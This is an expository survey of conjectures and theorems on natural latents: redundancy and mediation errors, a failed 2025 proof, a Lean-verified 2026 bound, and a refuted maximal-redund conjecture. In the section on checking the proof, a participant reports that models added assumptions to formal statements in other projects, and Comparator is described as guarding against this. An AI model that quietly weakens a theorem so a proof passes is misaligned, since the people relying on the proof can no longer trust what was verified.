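This is 19 times the original error, and making the detectors sound more rarely increases the ratio without limit. (The theorem assumes that no combination of values is impossible, but giving the impossible ones a minuscule probability hardly changes these numbers.)

This can happen because KL divergence is an average over the true distribution. In the original distribution, a flag never goes up while a detector is silent, so a factorisation that allows such flags adds very little to the divergence. After resampling, such flags do occur, and the average includes their full contribution. A commenter gave essentially this diagnosis, pointing out that the assumption and the conclusion use averages over different distributions.

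The detector example is consistent with the conjecture. The flag is a poor mediator, with a mediation error of about 2 × 10^−5 bits, but a copy of the first detector's state is a deterministic latent whose only error is less than a fiftieth of that. The failure was in one method of constructing a deterministic latent. Even so, Wentworth and Lorell wrote at the time that they were more than 80% confident the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They later added a note to the August proof saying that they had been unable to repair the step.

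### Changing the error measure

One response was to look for a different error. Wentworth and Lorell considered judging a latent only by its predictions about the observables, which means summing over Λ inside the divergence:

D_KL( P[X1, X2] || the sum over Λ of Q[X1, X2, Λ] )

Here Q is the factorised version of P. This measure ignores too much. For redundancy, Q is P[X1, X2] · P[Λ | X2], and summing over Λ gives P[X1, X2], so every latent has zero error. Mediation has a similar problem. If the observables are two independent fair coin flips and Λ records whether they match, the usual mediation error is 1 bit, but the new error is zero because both P and the summed Q make all four outcomes equally likely. A commenter pointed out that the difference matters to an agent that learns Λ and then makes predictions.

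### Chaining two redundancy graphs

Wentworth and Lorell did prove that applying two factorisations in a row costs no more than applying them separately, at least for the two redundancy graphs. They credited a language model with help in finding the proof. It uses three modified versions of P:

- Q = P[X1, X2] · P[Λ | X1], which forces redundancy from X1
- S = P[X1, X2] · P[Λ | X2], which forces redundancy from X2
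- R = P[X1, X2] · Q[Λ | X2], which forces redundancy from X1 and then from X2

The chaining inequality is

D_KL(P || R) ≤ D_KL(P || Q) + D_KL(P || S)

The proof begins by splitting the left side. The ratio S/R depends only on X2 and Λ, and P and S agree about the joint distribution of those two variables. It follows that

D_KL(P || R) = D_KL(P || S) + D_KL(S || R)

We still need to show that D_KL(S || R) ≤ D_KL(P || Q). For each value of X2, the distribution of Λ under S is an average of P[Λ | X1, X2] over X1, and under R it is an average of P[Λ | X1] with the same weights. Averaging both sets of distributions this way can't increase the KL divergence between them, which completes the proof.

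For Wyner's mediator, D_KL(P || R) is 0.171 + 0.060 = 0.231 bits, and the inequality allows 0.342 bits.

This is close to the resampling theorem but doesn't replace it. If Λ′ is drawn from P[Λ | X1], its true distribution is Q, so its remaining redundancy error is D_KL(Q || R). The chaining inequality instead bounds D_KL(P || R), which averages over the original distribution. In the smoke detector example, with the roles of X1 and X2 swapped to match, the quantity that chaining bounds is 0.029 bits per flag, and the one that the August proof needed is 0.28 bits.

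Wentworth and Lorell had hoped that chaining would hold for arbitrary graphs. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version. They also tested the case that combines one redundancy graph with the mediation graph and found no counterexamples, but they didn't prove that it holds.

### Resampling under the Jensen–Shannon divergence

At the end of October, David Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a resampling theorem with another measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

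JS(U, V) = ½ D_KL(U || M) + ½ D_KL(V || M), where M = ½(U + V)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the information that one sample gives about which of the two distributions it came from. Unlike KL divergence, its square root obeys the triangle inequality and is a distance.

Let ε1 = JS(P, Q) and ε2 = JS(P, S) be the redundancy errors of Λ from X1 and from X2, and let ε_med be its mediation error in the same measure. A latent drawn from P[Λ | X1] has no redundancy error from X1. Its other errors satisfy

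redundancy error from X2 ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε2)²

mediation error ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε_med)²

Both are at most 5(ε1 + ε2 + ε_med). If the three original errors all equal ε, the sharper bounds are 9ε, the same constant as in August.

That is because the proof follows almost the same path. The new redundancy error is JS(Q, R). The distance from Q to P is √ε1, from P to S it is √ε2, and from S to R it is at most √ε1, since averaging can't increase this divergence either. By the triangle inequality, the distance from Q to R is at most the sum of these three. The proof doesn't use the small-error approximation that broke the first one. Lorell also tested the bounds on three binary variables, using random samples and a search for violations, and found none.

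Under this measure, each of the detectors' original redundancy errors is about 0.005 bits per flag, and resampling only triples the one that remains, to 0.015 bits. Because the divergence averages over both distributions, the original errors already include a contribution from flags where a detector is silent.

Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure throughout the theory because it isn't additive, so the chain-rule proofs of the main theorems don't work for it. One reader defended KL divergence, arguing that its asymmetry is deliberate. It measures how much worse a wrong model is than the true one at predicting or compressing data that come from the true one. A mind that chooses its concepts for good prediction would then care about KL errors in particular. Another reader asked what this means for subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is the true one. If the first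 reader is right, the October theorem addresses a slightly different question from the one in the bounty.

### The search for a worst case

Harwood and Gillen kept looking for a proof or a counterexample in the original measure. In January 2026 they reported that they had found neither, although their numerical evidence supported the conjecture.

They studied pairs of binary observables and scored each latent by the sum of its three errors. For noisy-copy pairs, the best deterministic latent was always a constant or a copy of one observable. The best stochastic latent is the same constant when q is above 1/4. Below that, it is a relative of Wyner's mediator. At q = 0.1 the only difference is that it takes the common value of X1 and X2 about 96% of the time when they agree, instead of 99.7%. The errors for this pair, in bits, are:

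| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0.531 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.007 | 0.235 and 0.235 | 0.476 |
| The best stochastic latent | 0.059 | 0.105 and 0.105 | 0.269 |

The first three latents have the same redundancy errors in both forms because they have no private noise. The best deterministic total is 1.75 times the best stochastic total.

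The ratio peaks at about 1.82 when q is 0.11, where the constant and the copy are equally good. Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof for this family. They found an exact expression for the best stochastic latent and showed that every small change to it increases the total error, but they did not rule out a better latent further away.

Neither pairs with unequal probabilities of 0 and 1 nor observables with three values each gave a higher ratio. For the three-valued observables, long automated searches found ratios that clustered around 1.79. A few runs gave larger ratios, but only because the optimiser had missed a better latent. Such failures become more common as the number of values grows, so these searches provide little evidence about large systems. Harwood and Gillen were also encouraged by the exact case and by signs that the conjecture holds under the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

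The sum is a more lenient score than the bounty's, which limits each error separately. Three stochastic errors of at most ε can add up to 3ε, so if the totals never differ by more than a factor of 1.82, each deterministic error is at most about 5.5ε. The noisy-copy pair with q = 0.1 shows that the two scores differ. A stochastic latent can bring all three errors down to about 0.09 bits, while the best function of the two bits, whether both are 1, has a largest error of 0.235 bits, about 2.6 times as large.

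### Why the simple bounds weren't enough

Harwood and Gillen first tried to prove the conjecture using an upper bound on the deterministic error. The constant latent and the copies of X1 and X2 show that the best deterministic error is at most the smallest of I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2) and H(X2 | X1). If every stochastic latent had an error of at least 1/n of that minimum, the conjecture would follow immediately. They assumed that all three stochastic errors were smaller than this and tried to derive a contradiction, but failed.

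The two 2k-bit strings that share their first k bits show that this plan can't work in general, because the minimum is k bits but the smallest stochastic error is zero. A complete proof must therefore use deterministic latents that depend on the structure of the distribution, as the shared half does. Other functions of the observables are obvious candidates. Their redundancy errors are at most H(X1 | X2) and H(X2 | X1), but their mediation error has no such limit. Harwood and Gillen say it is at most I(X1; X2), but this fails when X1 and X2 are independent coin flips and the latent records whether they match, because the mediation error is then 1 bit and I(X1; X2) is 0.

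Another plan was to treat a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the latent copies X1 or X2, and the latent doesn't reveal which. For the noisy-copy pair with q = 0.1, the average redundancy error of the two copies is 0.235 bits on each side, but the mixture's is 0.186 bits. A mixture's redundancy error never exceeds the average of its components' errors, because KL divergence is convex.

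The conjecture needs a limit on how far mixing can reduce the error, and convexity gives only the opposite inequality. Harwood and Gillen tried known results that reverse it and obtained bounds of the form

stochastic error ≥ k × deterministic error − c

with k and c positive. The subtracted constant makes such a bound useless for small errors, which are the ones that matter most. The approach also left out the mediation condition, since the factorised distribution for mediation isn't a mixture in the same way.

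They called the problem frustratingly simple to state and suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve it within a year or two. Lorell's computer-checked proof came seven months later.

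## The computer-checked bound of 2026 and its limits

On 11 August 2026, David Lorell published a proof that a good stochastic latent always implies a good deterministic one. The 2025 proof had seemed to establish this, but it was flawed. Lorell used language models to help write the new proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

### The theorem

There is a single number C with the following property. For any X1 and X2 with finitely many values, some function of the observables, Λ_D = f(X1, X2), satisfies

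I(X1; X2 | Λ_D) + H(Λ_D | X1) + H(Λ_D | X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) ]

for every latent Λ. Lorell's first version had C = 1771. The observables can have any finite number of values, and C stays the same. One function also serves for every Λ, namely whichever makes the left side smallest.

For any single pair of observables, some constant works. According to *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity*, the tension region stays away from the point (0, 0, 0) unless an exact natural latent exists. Without one, the smallest stochastic sum is therefore positive. A constant latent keeps the smallest deterministic sum at or below I(X1; X2), so the ratio of the two is finite. With an exact natural latent, both sums can be zero. But the ratio might still grow without limit over a series of distributions, as the resampled error did in the counterexamples to the 2025 proof,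 and Lorell's theorem rules this out.

The theorem also proves the 2025 conjecture, which limited each error separately. Three errors of at most ε add up to at most 3ε, so the conjecture holds with n = 3C (5313 for the first version). Conversely, a proof of the conjecture with some n would give a sum bound with C = 3n, so the two forms differ only in the size of their constants.

### How Lorell and others checked it

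Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to write and formalise proofs with language models. Another researcher had tried to prove the same result with the language model Fable. After two weeks the model produced an argument with a large constant, but another week of formalising it kept exposing flaws, and the researcher gave up. If the argument had been written only in ordinary prose, it might have been accepted as a proof, as the 2025 argument was for two months.

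Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. But Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn that this doesn't show that the formal statement means what its reader thinks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

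Lorell's statement is easier to examine than many because it needs only finite sums and logarithms. By comparison, a recent formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena. Readers inspected Lorell's definitions and found them correct. Another researcher had formalised the conjecture by hand, without AI, before Lorell's announcement. A small amount of connecting code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of that version, which provided a more independent check.

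The same researcher ran the result through Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources. The person who wants the proof supplies a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The other party supplies a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then

1. builds both files in a sandbox, so that the code can't tamper with the check,
2. confirms that the two theorems and all the definitions they use are identical,
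3. confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and
4. runs the proof through the kernel again.

The second and third steps prevent a model from making the problem easier by changing the definition of entropy or adding an assumption. One participant in the discussion had seen models add assumptions in other projects.

The last step relies on Lean's kernel. Two weeks before Lorell's announcement, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that had let through a specially built "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. They warned in the July 2026 release notes that Comparator was vulnerable too. Leonardo de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, but only by exploiting a second, unrelated bug. Ordinary proof code could not trigger the bug in Lean's kernel, because the exploit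 had to send a malformed definition directly to the kernel. Formal proofs are also easy to recheck, so anyone can rerun Lorell's files on a corrected kernel.

### A proof nobody has explained

Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose, joking that it was unfit "for even impolite human company". Other researchers can still use the theorem in their own proofs, with no more risk than if they understood how it was proved. They can also change an assumption and see at once whether the files still compile.

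The theorem doesn't identify the function f. With finitely many outcomes, one can in principle find f by trying every way of grouping them. The noisy-copy pair has four outcomes, which can be grouped in 15 ways. Two observables with three values each have nine outcomes and 21,147 groupings, and two with four values each have more than ten billion. A constructive proof would give a method for finding f without this search, and Lorell has said that such a proof would be very welcome.

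A readable proof might also explain why such a short statement is so hard to prove. One reader suggested that either a missing intermediate theory would make the proof short, or the conjecture is slightly the wrong one. Lorell had no idea which was right, but hoped that a simpler proof would help. A smaller constant matters for the same reason. If the true value is about 2, a proof that reaches only 500 probably uses estimates too loose to reveal much about the problem's structure.

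### From 1771 to 96

The constant fell quickly once other people could edit the files. A contributor working with Fable reduced it to 698 with a proof using maximal correlation, which limits how well two people can agree on a shared bit. A later contribution reduced it to 96.

The first improvement shows why the exact statement of a formal theorem matters. An audit of the 698 version found that everything compiled, had no gaps, and used only Lean's three standard axioms. But the new number appeared in a separate theorem, and the main theorems still had 1771.

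Lorell's numerical tests kept producing a worst ratio of about 1.838, close to the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen had found, but another contributor published a Lean proof that C must be at least 1.948. A lower bound is much easier to prove than an upper one, because it needs only one pair of observables, one good stochastic latent and a check of the finitely many functions of that pair. The best constant is between 1.948 and 96, and Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5.

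The table shows how much the size of the bound's constant matters. If a pair shares 1 bit of information, a constant latent already has a total error of 1 bit. The last column gives the stochastic sum below which the theorem guarantees a smaller total error for such a pair.

| C | Bound on each deterministic error if every stochastic error is at most ε | Stochastic sum needed to beat a constant, in bits |
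|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 5313ε | 0.0006 |
| 698 | 2094ε | 0.0014 |
| 96 | 288ε | 0.0104 |
| 2 (hypothetical) | 6ε | 0.5 |

### Why the theorem bounds a sum

Because the theorem bounds the sum of the errors, one kind of error can be larger for the deterministic latent than for the stochastic one if another is smaller. If the stochastic latent is an excellent mediator but a mediocre redund, the theorem may give a function that is an excellent redund but a mediocre mediator. One reader wanted a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and only its redundancy errors may be larger, by a constant factor.

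The noisy-copy pair refutes this version. Let V reveal X1 with probability λ and be blank otherwise. Its errors are

- mediation: I(X1; X2 | V) = (1 − λ) · I(X1; X2)
- redundancy: I(V; X1 | X2) = λ · h(q) and I(V; X2 | X1) = 0

A deterministic latent must now have a mediation error of at most (1 − λ) · I(X1; X2), which excludes the constant for any positive λ. Every other function of the two bits has a total redundancy error of at least h(q). The four outcomes can be arranged in a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10, so that neighbours differ in one bit. Whenever a function takes different values on two neighbours, the bit they share doesn't determine the function, which adds h(q)/2 to the total. A function that isn't constant must change value at least twice around the ring, so its total is at least h(q). The copy of X1 has a total of exactly h(q).

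With λ = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the errors in bits are:

| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.5257 | 0.0047 | 0.5304 |
| A constant | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |

The constant function exceeds the limit on mediation error by only 0.0053 bits. Among the functions that meet the limit, the smallest redundancy error is 100 times that of V. At λ = 0.001 the factor would be 1000, so no fixed factor can work for every λ. However, the sums of the mediation and redundancy errors are close, and the copy of X1 has a smaller sum than V.

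V is an example of time-sharing, in which a coin flip decides which of two latents to use and the combined latent reveals the choice. In the stochastic form, each error of the combined latent is the weighted average of the two original latents' errors, so the achievable combinations of errors form a convex set. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) notes the same for the tension region. Deterministic latents can't use time-sharing because they can't depend on a coin flip. The noisy-copy pair has only 15 groupings of its outcomes, so its deterministic latents give at most 15 separate points, and a limit on one error can be slightly too low to allow one of them. Using the sum of the errors avoids this problem because the average of two sums is never below the smaller one, so time-sharing can't improve on the better of the two latents.

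Time-sharing stops being an advantage when there are enough independent pairs to divide up. With 100 independent noisy-copy pairs, a deterministic latent can copy X1 from the first pair and leave out the other 99. Its mediation error is 99 × 0.531 = 52.57 bits and its redundancy error is 0.469 bits, the same as for 100 separate copies of V.

The Gray–Wyner network, with its broadcast and private messages, extends this to other latents. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* shows that one can obtain the tension region from the achievable message rates by a simple change of coordinates. In those coordinates, the sum of the stochastic errors is

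3R0 + 2R1 + 2R2 − H(X1) − H(X2) − H(X1, X2)

where R0 = I(Λ; X1, X2) is the broadcast rate, and R1 = H(X1 | Λ) and R2 = H(X2 | Λ) are the private rates. Minimising the sum thus means finding the cheapest way to send the data if a broadcast bit costs 3 and a private bit costs 2. For the noisy-copy pair at q = 0.1, the entropies come to 3.469. Sending everything privately costs 4, broadcasting X1 costs 3.938, and the best stochastic latent costs 3.738.

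In a real network, the broadcast is a deterministic function of a long block of data. Gray and Wyner's coding theorem shows that such functions can get arbitrarily close to the best rates. The ratio between the best deterministic and stochastic sums therefore tends to 1 when the same pair is repeated many times. Large ratios can only come from systems that don't divide into many similar independent parts.

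### Weaker versions of the fixed limit

The reader who proposed the strict version accepted the counterexample and began to study a weaker version. The counterexample is sensitive to small changes, so several candidates for the weaker version remain.

One is to let the deterministic latent exceed the mediation error by a fixed amount η. In the noisy-copy example, the constant is then admissible when λ is at most η / I(X1; X2). With η = 0.01 bits, λ must exceed 0.0188 to exclude the constant, so the factor between the redundancy errors is below 53.

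Another is to let the deterministic mediation error be larger by a fixed percentage. If it may be up to 10% larger, the constant is admissible until λ reaches 1/11, so the factor is always below 11. If it may be twice as large, the factor is below 2. This version is easier to apply to systems of different sizes, because a percentage scales with the errors. The noisy-copy example doesn't refute it, but nobody has proved it.

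A third candidate keeps the sum and multiplies the mediation error by a weight w on both sides of the inequality. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. The theorem also implies a bound for any other weight, with the constant C · max(w, 1/w). For example, if C = 96, a weight of 10 gives a constant of 960. It is still unknown whether one constant works for all weights.

### More than two observables

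A contributor extended the theorem to any number of observables, n, and GPT-5.6 did most of the work. The contributor meant to prove the theorem for strong redundancy and had approved the formal statement, but the first Lean proof turned out to cover only weak redundancy, in which all the observables except one must suffice. The contributor then extended the proof to strong redundancy and every case in between, with a bound that depends on n.

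The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose X1 and X2 are copies of one fair bit, and X3 and X4 are copies of another. The latent that records both bits is an exact mediator and an exact weak redund, because removing one observable always leaves another copy of its bit. But each observable reveals only one of the two bits, so its strong redundancy error is 1 bit.

The theorem for two observables implies a bound proportional to n for strong redundancy. Let X be all the observables together, and let s be the sum of Λ's errors, which are TC(X | Λ) and I(Λ; X | Xi) for each i.

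1. Treat X1 as one observable and the rest as the other. Λ's three errors for this pair add up to at most s, so some function Λ_D has errors that add up to at most Cs.
2. Λ is a mediator for the pair and Λ_D is a deterministic redund. The theorem that a mediator determines a redund gives H(Λ_D | Λ) ≤ (C + 1)s.
3. Each Xi says nearly as much about Λ as all the observables do, and Λ nearly determines Λ_D. So H(Λ_D | Xi) ≤ I(Λ; X | Xi) + (C + 1)s.
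4. Λ_D is also a mediator for the pair, and Λ is a stochastic redund. The stochastic theorem gives I(Λ; X | Λ_D) ≤ (C + 1)s, so Λ adds little information about the observables once Λ_D is known. Replacing Λ with Λ_D in the total correlation then gives TC(X | Λ_D) ≤ TC(X | Λ) + n(C + 1)s.

The constant for the full sum is at most 2n(C + 1) + 1, which is 1941 for ten observables with C = 96. Each redundancy error is at most (C + 2)s, however many observables there are. The constant grows with the number of observables because of the total correlation and the number of redundancy errors in the sum.

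The first step of this argument fails for weak redundancy. In the example with four observables, X1 contains no information about the second bit, so the pair has an error of 1 bit even though every weak error is zero.

### What a constant near 2 would allow

The bias of a coin flipped in two batches of 1000 is a good test because its stochastic errors add up to about 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits. This is useless because the batches share only 3.9 bits, so even a constant latent has a total error of just 3.9 bits. With C = 2, the guarantee would be about 2 bits, which no constant meets here. The bias rounded to the nearest tenth does meet it, with a total error of about 1.6 bits.

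A constant of 96 is more useful for large systems with very small errors. Suppose two long strings share 1000 bits of information, each also contains 1000 bits that the other lacks, and some stochastic latent has a total error of 1 bit. A constant latent or a copy of either string has an error of 1000 bits, while the theorem guarantees a function of the strings with an error of at most 96 bits. But even C = 2 would add nothing for the noisy-copy pair at q = 0.1, because it would guarantee an error of at most 0.54 bits and a copy of X1 already achieves 0.469 bits.

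The size of C also matters for the dataset search that Wentworth and Lorell planned in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Suppose they find three variables that each mediate between the other two, with errors totaling 0.05 bits. With C = 96, the deterministic errors could total 4.8 bits, so the deterministic latent might be no better than a constant latent unless the variables share more than 4.8 bits of information. With C = 2, the deterministic errors would total at most 0.1 bits. Either observable alone would then identify the latent's value at least 95% of the time, because the probability that the best guess is wrong is at most half the conditional entropy in bits.

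The same numbers apply to translation between agents. If Bob's latent is an exact mediator, it leaves at most 4.8 bits of uncertainty about Alice's deterministic latent with C = 96, and at most 0.1 bits with C = 2. The constant also affects uniqueness, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives from the deterministic conditions. Two researchers who start from the same triple might find different functions that both satisfy the theorem's bound. With C = 96, one function could leave up to 9.6 bits of uncertainty about the other, enough for them to describe quite different things. With C = 2, the limit would be 0.2 bits.

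## Is there always a largest redund? A conjecture of 2025 and its refutation

When redundancy is exact, the component label contains everything that any redund conveys about the observables. In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* that there is also a largest approximate redund, which they called a maximal redund. A 2026 counterexample refutes the conjecture, although by a smaller margin than its author reported. A small change to the example makes the failure much worse.

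### The conjecture

The conjecture says that a single constant C works for every pair of observables and every ε. For each pair and each ε, there must be a latent Ω with three properties:

1. Ω is a redund: I(Ω; X1 | X2) ≤ Cε and I(Ω; X2 | X1) ≤ Cε.
2. Ω is nearly a function of the observables: H(Ω | X1, X2) ≤ Cε.
3. Ω captures every other redund: if both redundancy errors of Γ are at most ε, then I(Γ; X1, X2 | Ω) ≤ Cε.

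Wentworth and Lorell hoped for a C of about 2 or 3 and wanted the bounds to hold for large ε as well as small. Ω needs to contain only what some individual redund contains, not everything the observables have in common.

Two strings that share their first half and are otherwise independent satisfy the conjecture with C = 2. Ω is the shared half, which has zero error. A redund Γ can contain at most ε bits about the rest of each string.

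The obvious way to build Ω in general is to collect all the redunds into one long list. A reader suggested this and gave it a 30% chance of working. The reply was that this works in the exact case, but each approximate redund adds some noise, so the whole list can have far more entropy given the observables than any one redund.

### What a maximal redund would have given

A proof would also have settled the conjecture that a good stochastic natural latent implies a good deterministic one. Suppose Λ is a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε. Since Λ is a redund, Ω captures it, and the chain rule gives

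I(X1; X2 | Ω) ≤ I(X1; Λ | Ω) + I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Ω | X2) ≤ Cε + ε + 2Cε

The last term is at most 2Cε because H(Ω | X2) is the sum of a redundancy error and the private noise. Ω is therefore a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most (3C + 1)ε, or 10ε if C is 3. This is why a full solution was at first worth $1000, with $500 for each conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the second $500 in August 2025, when they claimed it themselves for their proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which later failed.

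A maximal redund would also have simplified numerical searches for natural latents. A researcher could have computed Ω and checked whether it mediates between the observables. If it didn't, no good natural latent would exist. Wentworth and Lorell planned to use the result in a new version of the Telephone Theorem, an earlier result about which information survives a long chain of relays.

### Many independent pairs

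The first serious objection came in the same discussion, from a commenter who imagined "toxic" information, in which something both observables share can't be separated from something only one of them has. The proposed example was the noisy-copy pair, where at q = 0.1 a copy of X1 contains 0.531 bits that X2 shares and 0.469 bits that X2 doesn't.

Let each observable consist of 100 such bits, one from each of 100 independent pairs. Copying X1's bit from any one pair gives a redund with an error of 0.469 bits, so there are 100 independent redunds. An Ω that copies all 100 has an error of 46.9 bits, and with enough pairs the error exceeds any fixed multiple of 0.469.

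This doesn't rule out a better choice of Ω that keeps most of what each pair shares and drops most of the rest. The commenter needed to show that reducing the redundancy error always loses shared information, at a rate that doesn't flatten out as the number of pairs grows. They thought this was intuitively obvious but tedious to prove, and posted an attempt by OpenAI's o3 model without verifying it.

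The objection has some force only if the noise is also weak. At q = 0.1, a C of 3 would let Ω miss 1.41 bits of each redund. A copied bit contains only 1 bit, so even a constant would capture it. At q = 0.01, the copy's redundancy error is 0.081 bits, so Ω can miss only 0.24 bits of the copy, and a constant is no longer enough.

The same commenter proposed testing the conjecture numerically by generating many sets of random variables and training a function Ω to have as much entropy as possible within the limits on its errors. The next step would be to train other redunds to share as little information as possible with Ω or with each other, and check whether Ω still captures them all. On small systems, this test could have wrongly supported the conjecture. With three independent pairs, copying all of X1 has only three times the error of copying one bit, so C = 3 is enough.

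### The erased string

In 2026, Grisha Pochuev posted a different counterexample, with a preprint and code for checking it. X1 is a string S of n random bits. X2 equals S with probability 1 − ε and is blank otherwise.

Each bit of S is a redund with error at most ε. X1 determines the bit, so one error is zero. X2 also determines it unless the string is blank. In that case the whole bit is missing, so the other error is ε × 1 = ε.

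Pochuev argues that Ω must therefore retain information about all n bits, even when X2 is blank. In that case X2 contains no information about the string, so everything Ω retains counts towards the redundancy error. X2 is blank with probability ε, and Ω then retains about n bits, so the error is of order nε. Since n can be arbitrarily large, no fixed C would be enough.

The argument is correct if Ω may miss only a fraction of ε. For example, if Ω must capture each bit to within ε/2, its redundancy error is at least nε/2. But the conjecture allows Ω to miss Cε, and if C is at least 1, Ω can omit the string whenever X2 is blank. This leaves only ε bits of uncertainty about each redund. The conjecture's condition applies to each redund separately, so the n small losses are not summed.

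Setting Ω = X2 does this. For any pair of observables, if a redund Γ has errors of at most ε, then X2 captures it to within ε, because I(Γ; X1, X2 | X2) equals I(Γ; X1 | X2). The only possible redundancy error of X2 is H(X2 | X1). In Pochuev's example, X1 determines everything about X2 except whether it is blank, so this error is h(ε), whatever the length of the string.

For a string of 1000 bits and ε = 0.001, the errors in bits are:

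| Ω | Redundancy error from X1 alone | Redundancy error from X2 alone | Uncertainty left about each bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.0114 | 0 | 0.001 |

The error of X2 is 11.4 times ε. This is far below nε, which is 1 bit, but more than the factor of 2 or 3 in the conjecture.

### Only a logarithm

For long strings, no other choice of Ω can bring the factor of 11.4 down to 3. Suppose Ω has all the required properties for some C.

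1. When X2 is blank, Ω contains at most C bits of information about S, because I(Ω; X1 | X2) is ε times that amount.
2. Guess every bit of S from Ω. A guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy, or Cε/2, so more than a quarter of the guesses are wrong with probability at most 2Cε.
3. When X2 is blank and n is much larger than C, more than a quarter of the guesses are almost always wrong, since C bits are too few to describe most of the string.
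4. Someone who knows X1 and Ω can count the wrong guesses. A high count happens with probability at most 2Cε and includes nearly every case in which X2 is blank, so at most about 2Cε bits of uncertainty about blankness remain.

Knowing Ω has thus reduced that uncertainty from h(ε) to about 2Cε, so I(Ω; X2 | X1) is at least about h(ε) − 2Cε. It must also be at most Cε. It follows that

C ≥ h(ε) / 3ε, approximately

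For small ε, h(ε)/ε is about log2(1/ε) + 1.44, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.001 the inequality already excludes any C below about 3.8.

Pochuev is therefore right that no fixed C works, but the required factor is of order log(1/ε), not n. It never exceeds the smaller of n and h(ε)/ε, because one can always choose X1 or X2 as Ω. At ε = 10^−6, C = 21.4 is enough, so the example alone would not rule out a theorem with a logarithmic factor.

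### Erasing each bit separately

Independent copies remove that possibility. Let X1 again be a string of n random bits, but let noise blank each bit of X2 independently with probability ε. Each bit of the string is still a redund with an error of ε. The redundancy error of X2 is n · h(ε), because someone who knows X1 is unsure which bits are blank. The redundancy error of X1 is nε.

No other Ω does much better. The chain rule shows that Ω's redundancy error for the whole string is at least the sum of its errors for the separate positions:

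I(Ω; X1 | X2) ≥ the sum over i of I(Ω; X1,i | X2,i)

The same holds with X1 and X2 swapped. It remains to find the least that one position must contribute.

Take a position with bit S. When it is blank in X2, a person who knows only X1 predicts Ω from the actual value of the bit. A person who knows only X2 makes the same prediction whether the bit is 0 or 1. Ω can't agree with both people unless it has the same distribution for both values, in which case it is useless for identifying the bit. To measure how similar the two distributions are, let

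B = the sum over ω of √( P[Ω = ω | S = 0] · P[Ω = ω | S = 1] )

B is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The position's two redundancy errors then add up to at least

ε · log2( 2 / (1 + B) )

B is also at most the square root of H(S | Ω). If Ω leaves no more than half a bit of uncertainty about S, B is at most 0.707, and the position contributes at least 0.228ε. Over n positions, the total is at least 0.228nε, so at least one of Ω's two redundancy errors is 0.114nε or more.

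With 1000 positions and ε = 0.001, this excludes every C below 114. A longer string excludes any larger C, provided that ε is small enough to keep Cε below half a bit. Adding a logarithmic factor to the bound doesn't save the conjecture, and neither does using any other bound that depends only on ε and shrinks to zero with it, because n can grow while ε stays fixed.

The same calculation supplies the step missing from the first objection. For a noisy-copy pair, the two redundancy errors total at least 0.457q if Ω leaves at most half a bit of uncertainty about X1. Two hundred pairs with 1% noise therefore contribute at least 0.91 bits, so one of the errors is at least 0.45 bits, above the limit of 0.24 bits for C = 3. The commenter had the right example a year before Pochuev, but Pochuev's version has the advantage that one can calculate most of its errors by hand.

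### Replies and repairs

Wentworth and Lorell had said they would consider partial payment for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar theorem. Pochuev asked for their assessment, but neither replied in the discussion. In August 2026 a reader of *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* asked whether there had been progress on redunds. Lorell answered only the reader's other question, about why the proof was so difficult.

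The commenter who raised the first objection had already suggested two repairs. One would make the permitted error proportional to the amount of shared information in the redund, measured as the entropy of Ω, minus its private noise, minus its larger redundancy error. For two observables, this measure simplifies to the smaller of I(Ω; X1) and I(Ω; X2).

This repair works for both strings. A single bit has 1 − ε bits of shared information and an error of ε, while the whole of X1 has n(1 − ε) bits and an error of nε. The ratio of error to shared information stays the same as independent pairs are added, so if the single bit qualifies as a redund, so does X1.

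The resulting guarantee is weaker. If ε is 1% and the string has a million bits, X1 qualifies as a redund even though X2 lacks 10,000 of its bits on average. Someone who wanted to translate Ω into terms that a person with only X2 could use would be missing a lot. The suggestion also leaves open how the third condition should scale, and nobody in the discussion proved a theorem of this form.

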